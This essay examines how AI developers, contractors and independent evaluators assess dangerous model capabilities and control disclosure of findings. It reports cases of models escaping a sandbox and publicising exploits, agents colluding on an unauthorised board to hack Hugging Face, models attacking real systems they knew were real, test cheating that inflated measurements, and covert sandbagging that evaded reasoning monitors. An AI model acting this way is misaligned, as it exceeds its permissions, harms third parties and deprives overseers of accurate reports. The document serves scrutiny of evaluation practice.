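Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic (2026), the founding partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

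Tests found a large jump in the model's ability to attack software, and Anthropic restricted access as a precaution. According to a footnote in the system card, this decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's safety framework. Under the framework, Anthropic assesses the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, while the card covers cyberattacks in a separate chapter. The framework would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model, which is a serious limitation for a policy meant to tie capabilities to safeguards. A company that was less worried, or shorter of money, could have followed the same rules and put the model on sale.

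### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the highest, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

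On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These precautions were similar to those taken for Opus 4.

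OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that Astra meets the threshold and is the first model the company has placed at this level.

The strongest evidence comes from two long tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-defended software, some standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and told it to break in. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and, within 12 hours, built an exploit that raised an ordinary user's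 privileges.

OpenAI also reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the model may have seen the flaws in that test during training. To check, the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. OpenAI says Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version too, and that it used two previously unknown flaws.

An outside test by the security firm Irregular was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

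The first condition for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the successes reported from the expert-led tests were against one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. This seems reasonable, since test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, and the failures in Irregular's tests may partly reflect how much time and computing power Astra had. Still, the designation is a judgement based on strong evidence, and another company with the same results might have said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability.

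The finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after the designation, because it judged that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

### What a company gains and loses from a finding

Astra is an example of how a finding can create problems for a developer and its customers. Besides the delay, OpenAI now monitors all external use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company that announces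 a model capable of breaking into hardened systems also gives regulators a reason to take an interest.

All this gives a company reasons not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities. Weak elicitation or a short test will produce a reassuring result without anyone falsifying anything. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

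Developers also have an incentive to exaggerate danger, because saying a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, accused Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding and exploiting a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But the official advisory, published 12 days before the launch, credited only an Anthropic researcher "using Claude", which could have meant an older model. The researcher, Nicholas Carlini, later confirmed that it was Mythos Preview, which settles the dispute if one accepts his word. The post still had a point about evidence, because outsiders had to rely on the company to learn which model had been used.

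An announcement can be both true and good advertising. Outsiders can test whether the capability is real, and UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview found it was a step up from earlier models. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* concluded that the truth probably lay somewhere between marketing hype and a major shift. The developer's motives are harder to establish. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model at launch, but it also gave access to some of the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic says the access programme has since grown to three tiers, which security teams can apply for.

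A company gains most from a finding that makes its model look powerful and the company look responsible, and least from one suggesting that it can't control its model. One would therefore expect companies to publish fewer findings of the second kind, but their system cards do contain some. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview, told to escape a sandbox and message a researcher, did so and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These disclosures count in the companies' favour, but readers can't know whether the companies left anything out.

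Developers can reply that nobody else can look this early. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI warned about Astra almost four weeks before release, while SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Few outsiders could pay to run dozens of agents for 41 hours on one browser. Staff also have context that helps them check claims about a model. When people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, colleagues followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought. An outsider with only the transcripts would have struggled to do this. These are good reasons to have in-house teams, but they don't show that the company should be the only judge of what those teams find.

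### What in-house teams miss

Despite its access and computing power, OpenAI was not the first to notice its most damaging incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Afterwards, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation those agents had been running, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. OpenAI could have measured its strong tendency to attack the wrong thing, at least under these conditions, but designed this test only after someone else had been attacked. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that having no failures in such tests does not establish that the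 model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic found its own three cases of models reaching real systems only when it reviewed old test runs. In an earlier example, from spring 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o endorse almost anything users told it in ordinary conversation. OpenAI withdrew the update after the public had been using it. Obsolete notes that days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee had boasted that this was the quickest update the company had ever shipped to its main GPT-4o model.

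These cases mostly concern propensities, which a team looking for skills can easily miss, but teams can miss capabilities too. Anthropic says that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and that it isn't confident it has found them all. It also says that its judgements rely increasingly on staff impressions, because many of the tests with objective scores are now too easy for the model. Staff who use a model every day form many impressions of it, but they also share assumptions about what to try. NPR reports that outside evaluators can think of new ways to probe a model and bring specialist knowledge that a developer may lack.

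Even a thorough assessment can go out of date. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished a simulated attack that no model had finished before, according to ARY News.

The most worrying gap is that a model may hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, monitors that read the model's reasoning often failed to notice. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if Astra tried to sandbag covertly. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main advantages that insiders have over everybody else, and it helps less if the model can leave out the relevant thoughts.

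## Contractors and outside experts hired by developers

AI companies test their models with the help of people who have grown dangerous viruses, worked on weapons or spent years breaking into networks. They hire many of these people from outside because they have little other work for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers set up, thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise.

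Developers also need outsiders with little expertise. An uplift study of novices requires dozens of people without laboratory training, a laboratory where they can work, and staff who can judge their work without knowing who had help from a model.

### What developers buy

In the smallest arrangements, developers hire an expert for a few hours. OpenAI (2023) invited specialists in fields from chemistry and biology to finance and child safety to join a Red Teaming Network. They didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI would call on members when a project needed their expertise, and pay them for their time. A member might work as little as five to ten hours a year. Members could still publish their own research, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and their work for OpenAI might stay confidential indefinitely. The public therefore heard about an expert's results mainly when OpenAI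 chose to report them, as it had with many earlier red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts.

The network was still running in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described it as extensive. By then, OpenAI had introduced two papers in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), one on testing by outside experts and one on automated testing. In *Early access for safety testing*, it had also invited safety and security researchers to apply to try its next frontier models before release.

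OpenAI has also begun to ask experts for more structured judgements. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists worked through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This makes better use of experts than asking them for clever prompts, but they can only guess at the novice score because they have forgotten what it is like to be a novice.

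Specialist firms sell whole tests, and often the software environments to run them in. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, using early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. Pattern Labs, which tests models' hacking skills, now calls itself Irregular. Two entrepreneurs founded the Tel Aviv company in 2023, and it raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that before a release it runs at least thousands of simulations, with the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and usually has 48 to 72 hours.

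OpenAI's outside biology tests of GPT-5 included SecureBio's virology questions and an assessment of whether the model could plan laboratory work. The biology and cybersecurity testers had versions of the model with and without safeguards.

Developers sometimes ask outside experts to review their tests rather than run new ones. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

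In a bounty program, the company pays for successful attacks rather than for hours worked. Anthropic, for example, paid bounties to people who found ways around Opus 4's classifiers. A bounty can stay open for a fixed period or indefinitely. If the company limits it to invited participants, it can check who they are and have them agree to secrecy before showing them questions about weapons. Crowdsourced testing uses short sessions with many people, who will try things that a small panel wouldn't think of. In both cases, the rules that participants accept when they join determine who owns an attack and whether the person who found it may publish it.

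Crowds and bounties are poor ways to measure a dangerous capability. A company can't safely give a crowd a helpful-only model, so the participants mostly test safeguards. If nobody claims a bounty, it's hard to know whether the safeguards were strong or the prize was too small.

### Who owns the result

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. In these excerpts, the contractor either keeps the right to use its work for research and academic publication, or OpenAI licenses that right back to it. Either way, the use must be non-commercial and must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication.

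The definition of confidential information includes the contractor's work product, the terms of the contract, and all outputs from models that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. It treats each version of a model separately, so a contractor who tests the same version that customers later get can expect the restriction on its outputs to end at release. A helpful-only version never goes on sale, so results from it stay confidential until OpenAI agrees otherwise, although they usually reveal the most about what a model can do.

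Another, looser excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. The contract excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing publication. They let a contractor disclose what a law or court order requires, but they don't let it warn a rival developer or a government on its own judgement. The excerpts are illustrative, so the full contracts may give contractors more freedom.

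Secrecy is easy to defend when a report would teach readers how to make a pathogen, but less so for a conclusion alone, such as that a model gives novices substantial help. A contractor bound to secrecy can tell the client about a dangerous capability it finds, but the client controls who else hears about it.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI says that compensation never depends on the result of the assessment.

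### A trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests measure a model's knowledge, so developers have to guess how much that knowledge would help someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to measure that help directly.

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

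The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 protections a month earlier. GPT-5 was added partway through.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

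The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and make more progress, even though they didn't help more people finish.

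Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access is therefore more likely to raise the success rate than to lower it, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease to more than a doubling.

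Records of what participants did help explain the result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. Novices were poorly placed to catch these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

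The paper does not name any single developer as the client. Active Site ran the trial on grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity funder) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The AI industry therefore paid part of the cost through the Forum, its joint body. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on the design, but the funders had no authority over it. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff at six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, helped with design and operations. The advance registration and blind assessment protect the main result fairly well against any pressure from these ties.

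### What the null result rules out

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but nine successes are too few to show that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little power to detect a real effect. A trial like this would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and still only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

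With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes out of 77 to pass the trial's own significance test, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. A developer would surely want to know about smaller effects too.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. Four successes out of 77 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 13%, well below the 40% that the researchers had assumed and the 27% that a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. So the trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn a typical novice into someone who could do this work unaided within eight weeks. It is also a reason to be careful with expert panels, including OpenAI's, that estimate how much a model would help a novice.

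The trial can't provide an upper limit on the danger from a determined attacker, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it that way. Some conditions made the work easier than in real life, because participants were given a working laboratory and supplies and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But it was also harder in some ways, because participants couldn't study in the evenings or ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their bench. An attacker with more time and better prompting might have got more out of the same models.

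Astra and Mythos Preview are also far stronger than any model the participants used, and a new trial might come out differently. But a trial like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, while a developer may want an answer in days. So other developers will probably adopt Anthropic's practice of running slow studies on one version and using quick tests to compare later ones, even though Hong and colleagues found that quick tests can be a poor guide to what people achieve in a laboratory.

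### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many older evaluations treated a model like a chatbot. Testing whether an agent can hack requires a network for it to attack, and developers often leave building it to a contractor. The contractor's mistakes can then hurt people who have nothing to do with the test.

In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests in environments that Irregular had built. The environments had a live internet connection, although at least some of the Anthropic and OpenAI models were told there was none. In one scenario, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain.

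Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, unnoticed at the time, in which models compromised three organisations over six test runs. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

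Irregular then notified its other clients. The public heard about the four companies over seven weeks:

| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public | What it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Irregular told it | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
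| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September | No one by name; it stressed training models to act responsibly |

OpenAI (2026) emphasises that its case with Irregular was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in, although some press reports conflated the two. The victim counts in the four disclosures can't simply be added up, because models from several developers targeted the same real domain.

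Anthropic was the most willing to share the blame. It said that neither company had known about the open connection and that both could have checked it or read the logs more carefully. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight". It said that incidents had occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity.

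In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, outside security experts criticize Irregular's account of the incidents. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec says that monitoring such tests is essentially the job Irregular sells. The account gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains that it also lacked dates, the names of those responsible for the fixes and any way to verify the fixes, so outsiders could not check any of it. He also objects to Irregular's claim that, because the cases shared a cause, they were "not materially separate incidents."

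Irregular's account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents happened in a different scenario. Irregular discusses only one of the three incidents in detail.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the affair is mainly about how companies manage their suppliers. One badly configured environment is a more ordinary failure than four developers losing control of four models, which would have been alarming evidence about the models. This seems right about the cause, but Irregular's further claim that the episode reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour is doubtful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on, while a newer research model stopped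 by itself once it realised. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that its incidents weren't a controlled comparison, but they are still evidence about propensity that the planned test would not have produced.

When one contractor tests models for four rival developers, a fault in its setup can affect all of them, but a warning from one can also reach the others. Irregular used the same faulty setup with all four, which is why Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the hacks as putting a spotlight on a startup that top labs trust. OpenAI had heard about the problem within two days of Anthropic alerting Irregular. The two developers would probably not have compared test records that quickly on their own.

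The public found out much later. In early August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The firm replied that it was still investigating and could not go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed its three cases on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had written about them. It also reports that Google had notified the authorities and made sure the three organisations knew. Google had felt that the hacks didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says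 its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

If Irregular's contract with Google resembles the excerpts that OpenAI has published, Irregular could not have named Google without Google's permission, even to correct the impression that only three companies were involved.

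## Independent evaluators, outside and inside the developer

An independent evaluator should reach its own conclusions about a model and be able to publish them. The first one to test a leading model, in 2023, had no right to tell the public anything. Evaluators have since gained much better access and somewhat more freedom to publish, but nearly always through agreements that the companies could have refused.

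### A test that was not an audit

OpenAI gave ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, early access to several versions of GPT-4 to look for risky abilities, including ones that would help a model gain power. The team could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer inputs and was sometimes better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in its system card that ARC would have to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities.

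ARC Evals became a separate non-profit and took the name METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work. METR later objected when people said it had audited GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered the tests, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR wanted to dispel the idea that it oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something was badly wrong.

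An auditor in the strict sense checks a company's claims against a standard and sees the records behind them. ARC Evals could only prompt some early versions of a model. That was still useful, but anyone who mistook it for an audit would have felt safer than the evidence justified.

Tests like this have since become routine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

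### One model and three time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h.

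In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

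The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

A made-up example shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 20 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a rate of three in five, or 60%, and a horizon a little above 20 hours, but it halves the data.

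Each treatment rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it took the shortcut. The 11.3-hour estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Counting cheating as success gives a horizon of over 270 hours, but the model may have shown only that it could find the answer key. Leaving out the cheating attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out removes mostly failures and overstates the model's ability. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

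METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems right, but METR's own test provided little evidence for it, so METR had to rely partly on data from the company it was evaluating.

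METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with monitoring the model's internal use, telling METR about incidents, and not training the model to make its reasoning look better. This inference is fairly weak, since a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss careful misbehaviour. METR partly accepted this, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and no ordinary test before release could rule that out.

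Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* suggests this might complicate METR's reassurance. The model might recognise tests less often, or it might recognise them and not write this down. METR had seen the model reason a good deal about the test environment, which makes the first explanation harder to accept.

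OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

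### Checking the developer's argument

Some questions about risk can't be answered with a test score. For example, whether a model might sabotage its developer depends on the model's skills, its tendencies and the developer's monitoring, and the developer knows the most about all three. Some developers therefore write a risk report arguing that the danger is low and ask an outsider to check it.

Anthropic wrote a pilot report of this kind in the summer of 2025. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Three general claims supported the argument:

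1. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, a critical review by one of its own teams, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a higher capability threshold. METR then sent a checklist of assumptions it expected its judgement to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in calls with staff. Among other things, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

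METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with the first claim and mostly with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be acting on misaligned instincts without writing out any reasoning about them, and that the report's tests might not show this. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

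METR raised two smaller objections that directly concern dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might hide its skills while waiting for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about the trend. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably do many hour-long software tasks if someone paid for very elaborate elicitation, such as taking the consensus of 1,000 attempts. It did not think this made sabotage likely, partly because of the expense.

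The reviewers also judged what Anthropic had removed from the public version, which readers can't do. METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the kind of evidence it had removed about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models.

An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many problems in the meantime, so the process improved the report. The public therefore saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first made.

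METR handled this better in 2026, when it published both its original and its updated review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but METR (2026) found that the evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

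METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion Anthropic reached in February if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems to have been right, although the argument in its report would probably not have convinced METR.

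This time the report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never made public, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not examine whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. A developer can avoid a review of its redactions by summarising evidence instead of including it and then redacting it.

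Such reviews also depend on the company's honesty. METR admitted after the 2025 review that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

### One report on four companies

In early 2026, METR tried a review that did not require a company to write its own case first. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided what non-public information METR could use, METR wrote a public report on all four.

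METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asks whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It divides the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions the agents could carry out.
- Motive: whether they might try.
- Opportunity: whether they would succeed, given the company's safeguards.

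METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to get substantially worse within months.

The companies had no right to approve the final text, an improvement on the terms for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was published a month later. They received a draft a week before publication, for information only, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

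But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR disclosing its departure. The public therefore can't know whether the four companies known to have stayed were the only ones that took part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it lost some interesting supporting detail this way.

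METR was unusually open about how its working relationships with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it softened them. Still, readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies was most careless.

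### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

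The incident showed that hundreds of agents could find a way to communicate and then attack a real company together, and that they would do so without being asked. The evaluation would normally have produced a score for each agent's hacking skill, and such a score leaves out both facts. OpenAI had started the evaluation itself, so the incident wasn't quite a rogue deployment as METR had defined it, but it came close, less than four months after the period METR had assessed.

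It also weakened METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen days before the attack began, METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a good sign. But OpenAI did not identify its own agents until 20 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership. The team was two METR employees and one researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after two further invitations. The article is critical, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. To read all the messages and files in six eight-hour days, the three people would have had to get through about eight a minute while doing nothing else.

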